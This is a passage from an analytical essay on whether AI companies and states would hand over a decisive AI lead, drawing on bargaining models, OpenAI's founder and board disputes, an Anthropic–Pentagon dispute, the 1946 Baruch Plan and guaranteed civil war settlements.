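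The two sides could reduce this danger by agreeing on terms before the inspectors start work. For example, they could agree that the leader gets 85 and the laggards 35 if the lead turns out to be decisive, and that the leader gets 65 and the laggards 55 if it doesn't. The leader is sure its lead is decisive and prefers 85 to the 80 it expects from holding on. The laggards are sure it isn't and prefer 55 to 45. Both can therefore sign while they still disagree. After the inspection, the side that was wrong still has no reason to walk away. If the lead is decisive, the laggards get 35, which is more than they could gain by waiting or attacking. If it isn't, the leader gets 65 instead of 55.

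Such a contract needs inspectors that both sides trust and measurements that neither can rig. The leader would gain 20 from a finding that its lead was decisive, so it would show the inspectors its best results. No inspectors trusted by both sides exist yet. Anthropic invited METR in under rules that let the company redact METR's findings, and CAISI belongs to one of the governments in the race.

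Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring data centres' energy use. An advantage of these methods is that they reveal little about how a model works. But growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so inspectors who only counted chips would probably have missed it. Inspectors need to see inside the laboratory, and a rival government then has to accept their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

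Even perfectly accurate tests of AI capability wouldn't settle whether a lead was decisive. Washington and Beijing could agree that the gap was seven months and that the rate of progress had doubled, and still disagree about whether China's submarines would survive an attack. A laggard with nuclear weapons can address this problem on its own by making the weapons harder to find and destroy. The more confident it is that it could retaliate, the less reason it has to strike if it learns that the leader is further ahead than it thought.

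## Could the people who run a leading project block a handoff their state would accept?

A government can't hand over advanced AI on its own. Founders, executives and senior researchers have to pass on the models and the know-how, shareholders own the company, and officials and a head of government have to approve the deal. Some of these people could lose a fortune, a job or their influence over the future, even if the handoff benefits their country.

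### When the country gains and the founder loses

In an invented example, a country gets 70 if its leading company keeps control of advanced AI and 85 if there is a handoff. The company's founder, whose payoff is counted separately, gets 5 by keeping control, partly from shares and partly from being in charge, and 1 after a handoff. The country gains 15 from the handoff and the founder loses 4, so the country could pay the founder 4 and still be 11 better off.

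But a later government might cancel the payment once it no longer needed the founder. If the founder thinks there is only a 25% chance of being paid, the country has to promise 16, which is more than it gains. The political Coase theorem fails here for the same reason it fails between states. Several people may also be able to block the handoff. If four of them would each lose 4, paying them all costs 16, and the deal fails even if they trust the government completely.

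*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models this gap between a country and the person who decides for it. It defines a decision-maker's political bias as their share of the gains from a war divided by their share of what the country puts at risk. A king who would keep 30% of the plunder but owns 10% of the country's wealth has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war exactly as the country would. Bias can be below 1, for example when a politician expects to lose office after a defeat.

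In the model, a war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's. Suppose a country has wealth w, its rival has wealth v, and the country would win with probability p. A leader with bias B wants war when:

B × p × G × v > (C + (1 − p) × G) × w

In one of their examples, both countries have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, C is 0.1 and G is 0.4. The left side is then 20B and the right side is 30, so a leader wants war only if their bias, B, is above 1.5. An unbiased leader (B = 1) would pay up to 10 to avoid war, which is exactly enough to keep the peace with a leader whose bias is 3. If both leaders have a bias of 3, they fight even though both sides know the odds and could make binding promises, and each country loses 10 on average. Two unbiased leaders who can make payments and commit to peace never fight in this model.

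A race for advanced AI can give a founder a high bias. The founder may collect an enormous share of the proceeds if the company wins, but loses about as much as anybody else if the race ends in catastrophe. Senior researchers with large shareholdings have a weaker version of the same incentive. An official with no shares may lean the other way and accept a handoff too readily, because voters would blame the official for an accident but give little credit for a technological lead.

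A country can also benefit from having a stubborn decision-maker. In the example, the country whose leader has a bias of 3 receives 10 from its unbiased rival. A government negotiating a handoff could likewise ask for better terms by pointing to a founder who will never agree. But this tactic can lead to war when nobody knows the stakes in advance. If G turns out to be 0.6 instead of 0.4, the leader with a bias of 3 would need about 16.7 to stay at peace, but the rival will still pay only 10. A leader with a bias of 2 would avoid war in both cases but get only 5 when G is 0.4. Jackson and Morelli find that a country fairly confident that G is 0.4 will choose the more biased leader and accept some risk of war.

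People who would lose from a handoff can block it only if they have enough power. Acemoglu and Robinson point to the Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines and fought the change, but had too little political power to prevent it. On this view, an ordinary employee whose shares would lose value could do little to stop a handoff. A chief executive who expects to run the receiving body has little reason to object. The people most likely to block a handoff are those who control the project now and would lose that control.

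### What leaders expect after they leave office

Heads of government may risk exile, prison or death if they lose office. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) found that about 8% of leaders who left by regular means, such as an election, suffered one of these outcomes, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly, usually through a coup.

Suppose signing a handoff would give a ruler a personal benefit of 5 but raise the ruler's chance of losing office from 20% to 40%. If losing office means a quiet retirement, which the ruler counts as a loss of 10, signing adds an expected loss of 2, and the ruler signs. If it means prison, which the ruler counts as a loss of 100, signing adds an expected loss of 20, and the ruler refuses.

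Goemans had earlier used this reasoning to explain why German and Russian leaders kept fighting in the First World War after they realised they were losing. He attributed it to the punishment they were likely to face after losing office, rather than to their overall chance of losing it. Leaders may even start a war to protect themselves at home. Goemans cites Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, whose 1978 invasion of Tanzania seems to have been mainly an attempt to deal with rebellious soldiers in his own army.

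*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) models how leaders' fear of losing office affects bargaining. In the model, leaders concede more when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when losing office is less dangerous. Both conditions are more typical of democratic leaders, which may help explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

The gap between 8% and 80% doesn't measure the effect of a coup alone, because brutal rulers are probably more likely both to provoke a coup and to suffer after it. The finding also applies much better to autocrats than to an American president or a company director. An autocrat who relied on advanced AI to watch the army and the public would have a particularly strong reason to keep it, since giving it up could make a coup easier.

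### How insiders can resist

Company insiders have several ways to resist a handoff, and the state has an answer to most of them.

| What insiders can do | Why it can work | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The other side may lose patience or leverage | Set deadlines and reduce payments for late compliance |
| Lobby | Officials may depend on the company or own its shares | Ban such holdings and publish the terms |
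| Litigate | A court may freeze the transfer for months | Pass a clear statute and offer fair compensation |
| Resign together | The project may stall without them | Offer retention pay and recruit from rivals |
| Withhold know-how | Nobody can check what an engineer has left out | Pay for working results |
| Move assets abroad | Foreign data centres are beyond the state's police | Use export controls and put inspectors on site early |
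| Shape what the state believes about the lead | Officials rely on the company's own data | Require reports, run tests and protect whistleblowers |

A company could resist a handoff without openly refusing one by misrepresenting its lead. Like a state facing its rivals, it could exaggerate the lead to keep control or play it down to avoid being seized. Officials who can't check its claims may negotiate on false assumptions.

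*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that technical teams in a government-run project report at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Staff could also raise objections through a representative who keeps their names secret. A government could require something similar of private laboratories before any handoff. These rules would help the government most if they applied before a laboratory knew which answer would serve its interests.

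The state's ordinary powers are already considerable. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) notes that the US government controls much of what defence companies do without owning them. It is their main customer, grants security clearances, and restricts what foreigners can see. It can also place its own staff in their factories and block foreign investors.

Defence companies have limited the risk of expropriation by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. Bostrom thinks AI companies might find it harder to protect themselves this way, because they could make vast profits while employing few people and being blamed for job losses. He suggests other safeguards, including keeping data centres and model weights abroad. These would protect investors from expropriation, but could make it harder for the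 state to deliver what it had promised a receiving body.

A government may also be able to compel companies to cooperate. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a government could use the Act to secure most of the computing power for frontier training. This would in effect ban such training outside the government's own project without formally nationalising any company. This use of the Act is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

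### The founders' dispute at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders argued about control in 2017, long before they had a valuable product. They had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they discussed adding a for-profit company to their nonprofit. By OpenAI's account, Elon Musk, then a major funder, wanted a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

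In September 2017, Musk responded to worries about his control of OpenAI by writing that he would clearly control the company at first, but that this would change quickly as the board grew. His email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages from later litigation and from the company's posts. Two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, weren't reassured, and a week later they told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News reports in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil over avoiding AI*.

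They feared that Musk would keep this control once the company made real progress, whatever he currently intended. He had argued that their freedom to leave was their greatest protection. They replied that this freedom would protect them much less once the company was on track to AGI, because the company would then matter more than any individual. Their concern is almost exactly the problem of shifting power, and it arose while they and Musk were trying to set up a company together.

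The two also had doubts about Sam Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes their email asking him whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. In early October, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, an intermediary told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to show their commitment to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, so each side wanted the other to prove its commitment first.

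The emails show that a personal struggle over control can wreck a deal among people who share a stated goal, even years before the technology exists. But the founders were deciding whether to grant control, and none of them had a working system to give up. Money also mattered, and both sides in a bitter lawsuit chose which messages to emphasise. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit over OpenAI's departure from its original structure, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict settled legal claims and isn't evidence of what each founder would have done with control of an AGI.

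### When OpenAI's board tried to use its power

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

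Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI is the clearest evidence that people inside a leading project can defeat a decision by those with formal authority over it, even without a lawsuit or a vote. Employees' threat to leave was believable because they could take their know-how to a company that had the chips and money to use it. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since a planned sale of employee shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Personal loyalty and the board's failure to explain its decision probably mattered too.

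A government would be in a much stronger position than that board. It could explain its decision to the public, stop a rival company from hiring the staff, and control access to chips. If every domestic laboratory became part of the same project, the staff could find comparable work only abroad. Their leverage would also shrink if AI took over more of the research, particularly if the systems were loyal to one individual.

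### A laboratory against its own government

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said publicly that these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger to it.

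When Anthropic continued to refuse, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the supply-chain label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while that case continued.

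A laboratory can therefore refuse its government on an important question and get at least temporary help from the courts. The government could punish the refusal by taking its business elsewhere, which was much easier because a competitor was ready to replace Anthropic. If one company were far ahead of the others, that threat would be weaker and the government would be more tempted to use compulsory powers.

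The dispute was about terms of use, so it doesn't show whether the government could have obtained the weights or made the staff cooperate. The government also wanted fewer limits on its use of AI, whereas a handoff might impose more. Anthropic defended its refusal on principle. An executive could likewise block a handoff because they sincerely believed the new holders would misuse the technology, and money wouldn't remove that objection.

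### Can the state buy their consent?

Compensation should work best for ordinary shareholders, because a government can estimate what their shares are worth and pay them in cash or in a claim on the receiving body's income. If advanced AI makes the world vastly richer, even a small claim could satisfy almost any material wish. Bostrom's example is that owning 1,000 galaxies rather than 10 solar systems would hardly matter to most people's needs. But he adds that some people want things that depend on their position relative to others. If two founders each want to be in charge, a government can't satisfy both, even if it makes them equally rich.

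The form of payment also matters. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which the two sides can't make binding promises, and a payment of 8 keeps the peace but a payment of 10 leads to war because it makes the recipient much more likely to win. Chips or voting shares could similarly help a reluctant founder resist the rest of the handoff, so cash or non-voting shares would be safer.

Bostrom wants to let political and business elites around the world invest in AGI companies, so that they have a personal reason to oppose expropriation. This might protect foreign investors well, but it would also create a powerful group with a reason to oppose a handoff. The government would have to let them keep much of their expected income after the handoff, which would leave less for everyone else.

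Some insiders could keep their jobs, which would preserve know-how and let senior researchers keep influencing safety. Many of them may value that influence more than money. This would work less well for a founder who wants control, because a job powerful enough to satisfy them might leave the receiving body only nominally in charge. A fixed term as technical director, without the power to copy or deploy models alone, seems a more reasonable compromise, though the founder would still have to trust the new board not to end the term early.

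Executives might also want immunity from prosecution, for fear that once they no longer ran an indispensable company, officials would investigate old safety claims or breaches of export rules. A guarantee against prison could matter far more to an autocrat.

Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, studied the fates of dictators from 1875 to 2004. Those who managed to impose a constitution that lasted into the new democracy were less likely to suffer severe punishment after giving up power. A dictator strong enough to impose a constitution might have escaped punishment anyway. Albertus and Menaldo used statistical methods to account for this and still found an effect, though such methods can't remove the doubt completely.

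Chile's legal guarantees protected Augusto Pinochet for years but didn't bind other countries. The constitution his government introduced in 1980 allowed him to remain head of the army until 1998, eight years after he gave up the presidency, and then to become a senator for life. In October 1998, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge. He eventually returned to Chile, where the courts removed his immunity, but he died in 2006 without a conviction. An AI executive with interests in many countries would need guarantees from more than one government.

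One objection is that this protection rewards obstruction, because the people most able to wreck a handoff get the best terms while those who cooperate early get little. Albertus and Menaldo's *Gaming Democracy* (2014) found that democracies with constitutions inherited from autocrats redistribute less, so the concessions that secure a peaceful exit can disadvantage the public long afterwards. In Jackson and Morelli's model, the prospect of payments encourages countries to choose more biased leaders, which can make war more likely. An executive who expects a reward for giving way could similarly prepare to obstruct a handoff by leaving key methods undocumented or moving model weights abroad.

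A government can reduce this problem by publishing one set of terms for everyone in a given post before negotiations begin, and by cutting the payment to anyone who delays. It can also exclude serious crimes from any immunity. These rules wouldn't remove the incentive to obstruct, but in the founder example they would make it easier to pay the founder 4 for a real loss rather than 10 in response to a threat.

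### Binding the owners in advance

Owners might promise to step aside before they know whether their company will lead. They give up little by promising at that stage, and they may sincerely want a rival to make the same promise. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. But OpenAI decides whether another project qualifies, and no rival has an obvious way to force it to act.

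OpenAI's limit on profits illustrates how such promises can weaken. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In May 2025 it announced plans to remove the cap and turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Altman said that demand for AI tools was greater than "we thought there was going to be" and that more capital would help the company pursue acquisitions (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. A profit cap matters only if profits become very large, which is also when the owners have the strongest reason to remove it.

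A charter would bind owners more firmly if they needed an outsider's consent to change it. The state could hold a special share with a veto over amendments, or make the promise a condition of a licence. Either would stop the owners from releasing themselves from the promise on their own, though a later government could still agree to release them.

The leading companies are now so valuable that their owners are unlikely to accept such a clause without getting something in return. But the companies still need some things that only a state can provide. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined foreign governments without state help. While a company still needs that help, a government could make it conditional on a binding promise to cooperate with a later handoff.

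## Why did the United States not hand over the atomic bomb in 1946?

In 1946 the US government owned every atomic bomb and the plants that made them, so no founder or shareholder could block a transfer. That June it offered to give them up to an international authority. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare case in which influential people in a state with a monopoly on a new technology seriously considered giving it up. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

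### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how to control the technology. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that prepared the American position. The committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, did much of the drafting.

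*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) argued that inspectors alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous plants, which would be spread among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the seizure would alert other countries, which would have plants on their own soil to fall back on. States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be very hard to turn into bombs. Denaturing was speculative and never worked as hoped.

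The consultants who drafted the plan had not meant to include a timetable for the American handover, but Acheson's committee insisted on one. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, recounts the argument. Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Acheson wanted the United States to stop after the first stage if other countries showed bad faith. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wanted the stages to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them." The consultants feared that writing so much distrust into the plan would put other countries off.

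Their compromise specified only the first step, control of raw materials, and left most of the rest to negotiation. The report also assured Americans that if the scheme collapsed during the transition, the existing plants would still be in the United States.

### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier popular with Congress, to present the plan. Baruch kept the authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His most important change was to add punishments that no great power could veto. In his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and share its know-how only when both the controls and the punishments were in place. He argued that punishment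 had to be fast because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months.

The veto took up much of the debate that followed, though it probably mattered less than Baruch thought. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other members could respond however they liked, including by war, regardless of how the Security Council voted. But the Soviet Union had reason to care about the veto, because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Baruch had also told the American public that the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

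Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and UN committees would then deal with information and compliance. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a closed meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council could punish violators, though the veto would still apply under his plan.

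| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | The authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium | The same, with free access for inspectors | States ban the bomb and destroy existing ones |
| Who is exposed | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | United States |
| Next step | The authority begins research and receives American secrets as it needs them | Inspection and veto-free punishment take effect | UN committees exchange information and check compliance |
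| Who is exposed | Soviet Union to American bombs, and the United States to faster rivals | Soviet Union | United States, to secret bomb-making |
| Last step | The United States gives up its bombs and plants | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and shares its know-how | National courts and the Security Council deal with violators |
| Who is exposed | Everyone, to a state that seizes a plant | Everyone, to a state that seizes a plant | Every state that keeps its word |
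| How long the first side stays exposed | Probably years, with no end date | Until control is "fully effective", with no date | From the third month until the checks work, with no date |

Under either American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States could go on building bombs. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their ore, and Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have quit after the uranium survey, still holding its bombs and knowing a good deal about the Soviet programme.

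Gromyko proposed one agreement to abolish the bombs and a second, later one on control. This would have left the United States without its main weapon while the Soviet Union still had far more troops in Europe. Wu notes that even the Soviet side recognised that nothing guaranteed the second agreement would follow. The Soviets asked what assurance they had that the Americans would ever destroy their bombs, and got only a pledge to do so when the safeguards were good enough.

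The delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The Americans wanted to dismantle the bombs and put the nuclear fuel to peaceful use under international control, because anyone who kept the fuel could make new bombs. The Soviets agreed that the fuel should be kept, but they refused to discuss controlling the fuel separately from destroying the weapons.

On 30 December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's main proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Commission continued its discussions until November 1949, by which time the American monopoly was over.

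### How long would the monopoly last?

Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves usually estimated twenty years. The consultants mentioned both short and long estimates and wrote that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

Under these estimates, the United States would have given up very different amounts in a handoff. Suppose the transition to international control would have taken five years, though none of the plans set a timetable. If the Soviet Union could build a bomb in four years, the American monopoly would have ended before the transition was complete. But the United States would have given up fifteen years as the only nuclear power if the Soviets needed twenty.

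A short monopoly also made the American plans less attractive to the Soviet Union. If it expected to have a bomb in four years, accepting a plan would have meant stopping its own work and then waiting another year, without a bomb, for the Americans to keep their promise.

Truman believed Groves's forecast, and Zaidi and Dafoe blame secrecy for much of its error. Groves based the forecast partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Few of his critics knew about this effort, so he could dismiss them as uninformed. He also thought Soviet industry was too backward to use poorer ore quickly. But the Soviets obtained good ore much sooner than he expected.

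Few officials knew how weak the monopoly was. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. Secrecy may have made the bomb more useful in diplomacy but harder to bargain away, because serious talks with the Soviet Union risked revealing the number.

### What the two governments believed in private

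Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to show how carefully they managed their position. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. The next month Molotov proposed adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved within two days. Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from the bomb.

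The Americans also had doubts. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others couldn't arm. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to remain dominant for decades. Lilienthal and Oppenheimer were more sincere, but they no longer made policy. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

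### Was it a commitment problem?

The quarrel over stages looks very much like a commitment problem, since each side wanted the other to go first. But it is not clear that both would have accepted a deal in 1946 even if someone could have enforced it. Stalin expected to catch up and seems not to have feared an arms race, and most American policymakers weren't very worried about one either. If both sides thought they had little to lose from an arms race, few agreements could have been better for both than racing.

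Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." Stalin may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, or only because no American promise to disarm was believable. The cables don't show which is right, because nobody offered him a guarantee he might have trusted.

Bad faith explains much of the behaviour after the middle of 1946. The historian Shane Maddock goes further, arguing that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". That seems too simple, because Baruch also had reason to fear for American security if the Soviets cheated, and he was vain enough to object to being a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Bad faith also doesn't explain why the consultants, who believed in their plan, had to add stages that the Soviets would dislike.

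Ideology made the United States and the Soviet Union quicker to suspect each other, and disputes over Iran, Poland and Germany added to the suspicion. But ideology can't be the whole explanation, because the two countries signed their first agreements limiting strategic arms in 1972, when they were still ideological enemies. By then each could survive a first strike and retaliate, and satellites let them count each other's missiles without sending inspectors.

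In 1946 inspectors would have had to travel through the Soviet Union, and Stalin had good reason to fear what they would find. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb. American planners found it extremely hard to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities, and an honest survey of Soviet uranium and plants would have given the planners a target list. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

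Soviet fear of inspection was probably the biggest obstacle to an agreement because it made the commitment problem so hard to solve. The United States wouldn't disarm until it could inspect the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union wouldn't allow inspections while the United States was still armed.

### Could they have agreed?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Better-informed officials and a less stubborn negotiator would probably not have changed the result. The Nuclear Museum is more hopeful. In its introduction to Acheson's letter presenting the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), it calls the report an opportunity to avoid a nuclear arms race and notes that Baruch then changed the terms.

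The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have taken "a more accommodating course" towards the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe mention this as one of several remote possibilities, and admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. If Zubok is right, the refusal depended partly on Stalin himself, which is a useful check on Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion. Still, a friendlier Soviet leader would have faced the same order of steps and the same American bombs, so he would have needed either unusual trust or a better plan.

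### What is different about AI

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan depended on physical things that are hard to copy. An authority that controlled uranium mines and separation plants could prevent most new bombs, and a country that handed over a stockpile no longer had it. A leader in AI could secretly keep a copy of its model weights, so the dispute over "destruction" would be even harder to settle. Chips are more like uranium than weights are, but states would have to divide them between dangerous and harmless uses, as the consultants tried to divide nuclear fuel, and the same chips can often serve both. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took this more modest approach.

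A government that made an offer like Baruch's for AI would first have to persuade the companies that own the models. AI also earns large sums already, whereas the economic value of atomic energy was still unclear in 1946, so a country that gave up AI would lose income as well as a weapon.

Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect its accident risks to be harder to grasp. They also point out that extra bombs add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, while there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. An actor that is behind in AI may never feel that it has enough to stop racing.

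AI also leaves much less time to negotiate. Six and a half months passed between Baruch's speech and the December vote without agreement on the first step. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so by the end of a negotiation that long, the laggards might roughly match the models the leader had at the start, while the leader has moved on to better ones.

A seven-month lead in AI should be easier to give up than a twenty-year monopoly on the atomic bomb. But a government that expects its lead to become permanent would have even more reason to refuse than Groves had. Company secrecy could also make that forecast hard to challenge, as secrecy about uranium did for Groves's forecast.

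## What happened to others who gave up power in return for promises?

In 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave anything up first, so neither found out whether the other would keep its word. Other actors have given up weapons, territory or authority in return for promises, with very different results.

### Civil wars, where somebody has to disarm

Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20% of civil wars did. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) argues that civil wars rarely end this way because the government and rebels have to end up with one army, whereas two countries that make peace can each keep their own. A faction that has disbanded its troops can neither punish a broken promise nor survive an attack.

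Walter studied 41 civil wars that ended in those years. She counted a war as settled only if the two sides bargained over the terms, the opposition survived as a serious opponent, and the peace lasted at least five years. She also checked whether an outside power had promised to protect the factions while they carried out the deal. The weakest guarantees were public promises by a foreign leader, and the strongest came with at least 10,000 soldiers.

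| | Wars | Settled | Ended in outright victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious talks, with an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Serious talks, without one | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| No serious talks | 24 | 0 | 24 |

Sixteen of the 17 sets of talks produced at least a ceasefire accord, so agreeing on terms was not the main difficulty. Walter also found little connection between settlement and ethnic hatred, the presence of a mediator, or how easily the factions could have divided the country. The two deals without a guarantee, in Colombia and Yemen, came in wars where the rival parties had no organised armies of their own to disband.

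The 1979 settlement in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, shows what frightened factions asked for. Robert Mugabe's rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, some of whom would stay with the rebels at their assembly camps. Many of the camps were close to a border, so the rebels could flee if attacked. The white minority kept a fifth of the seats in the lower house, control of the air force, and British citizenship in case they had to leave. Mugabe had said earlier that he would rather let Ian Smith, the white prime minister, have every seat in parliament while the rebels held the army. He said that a majority in parliament with Smith in charge of the army was "not transference of power at all." A leader in AI might likewise doubt that a large share of votes in an international body would give it real power if that body controlled all the AI chips.

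Guarantees may have a perfect record because outside powers offer protection only when they expect a deal to hold anyway. Walter tested this by looking separately at the 17 wars with talks, and the link between guarantees and successful settlements remained strong. She also found that factions typically agreed on political questions first and then got stuck on security. In Uganda, for example, the two sides agreed in 1985 to share the government and the army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms. That fits her theory, but Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected the deal to fail.

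Some of Walter's classifications also make guarantees look more effective. In Chad, the factions signed an accord in 1979 after hearing that a neutral African force would come. The force didn't arrive on schedule, and the war resumed. Walter counts Chad among the wars without a guarantee, but a faction deciding whether to disarm can't know in advance whether its protectors will turn up. She also counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. If Chad counts as a broken guarantee and Lebanon as a failure, the success rate with guarantees falls from six out of six to five out of seven. Among the wars with talks but no guarantee, it is two out of ten. The difference is still large, but the sample is tiny.

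A deal can hold for five years and still fail later, as Sudan's 1972 deal did. It relied on a promise from Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, and on a southern regional government and a southern army command split equally between northerners and southerners. Ethiopian soldiers deposed the emperor in 1974. In 1983 Sudan's president broke up the southern government, and a second civil war began that lasted more than twenty years.

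Later research supports a weaker version of Walter's claim. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020) reviews many statistical studies and finds a very strong link between peacekeepers and reduced violence, but also points to limits in the research. Maekawa, Arı and Gizelis note in *UN involvement and civil war peace agreement implementation* that many studies credit guarantees with getting agreements signed, but that it is less clear how outsiders affect what happens next. Rohner concludes that peacekeeping can be important when combined with shared political and military power and measures to build trust. In a later book, Walter herself gave power-sharing pacts a central place alongside guarantees.

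Researchers also disagree about whether a guarantee needs to involve force, a question that *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* addresses. In Nicaragua, one of Walter's six successes, the outside force consisted of 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, who could hardly have stopped an army. El Salvador's war ended in 1992 with UN observers and police but no combat troops. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, examined what leads outside powers to offer guarantees, which earlier research had not studied systematically. This matters for Walter's claim because some of the apparent effect of guarantees may come from the kinds of war in which outside powers offer them.

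### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

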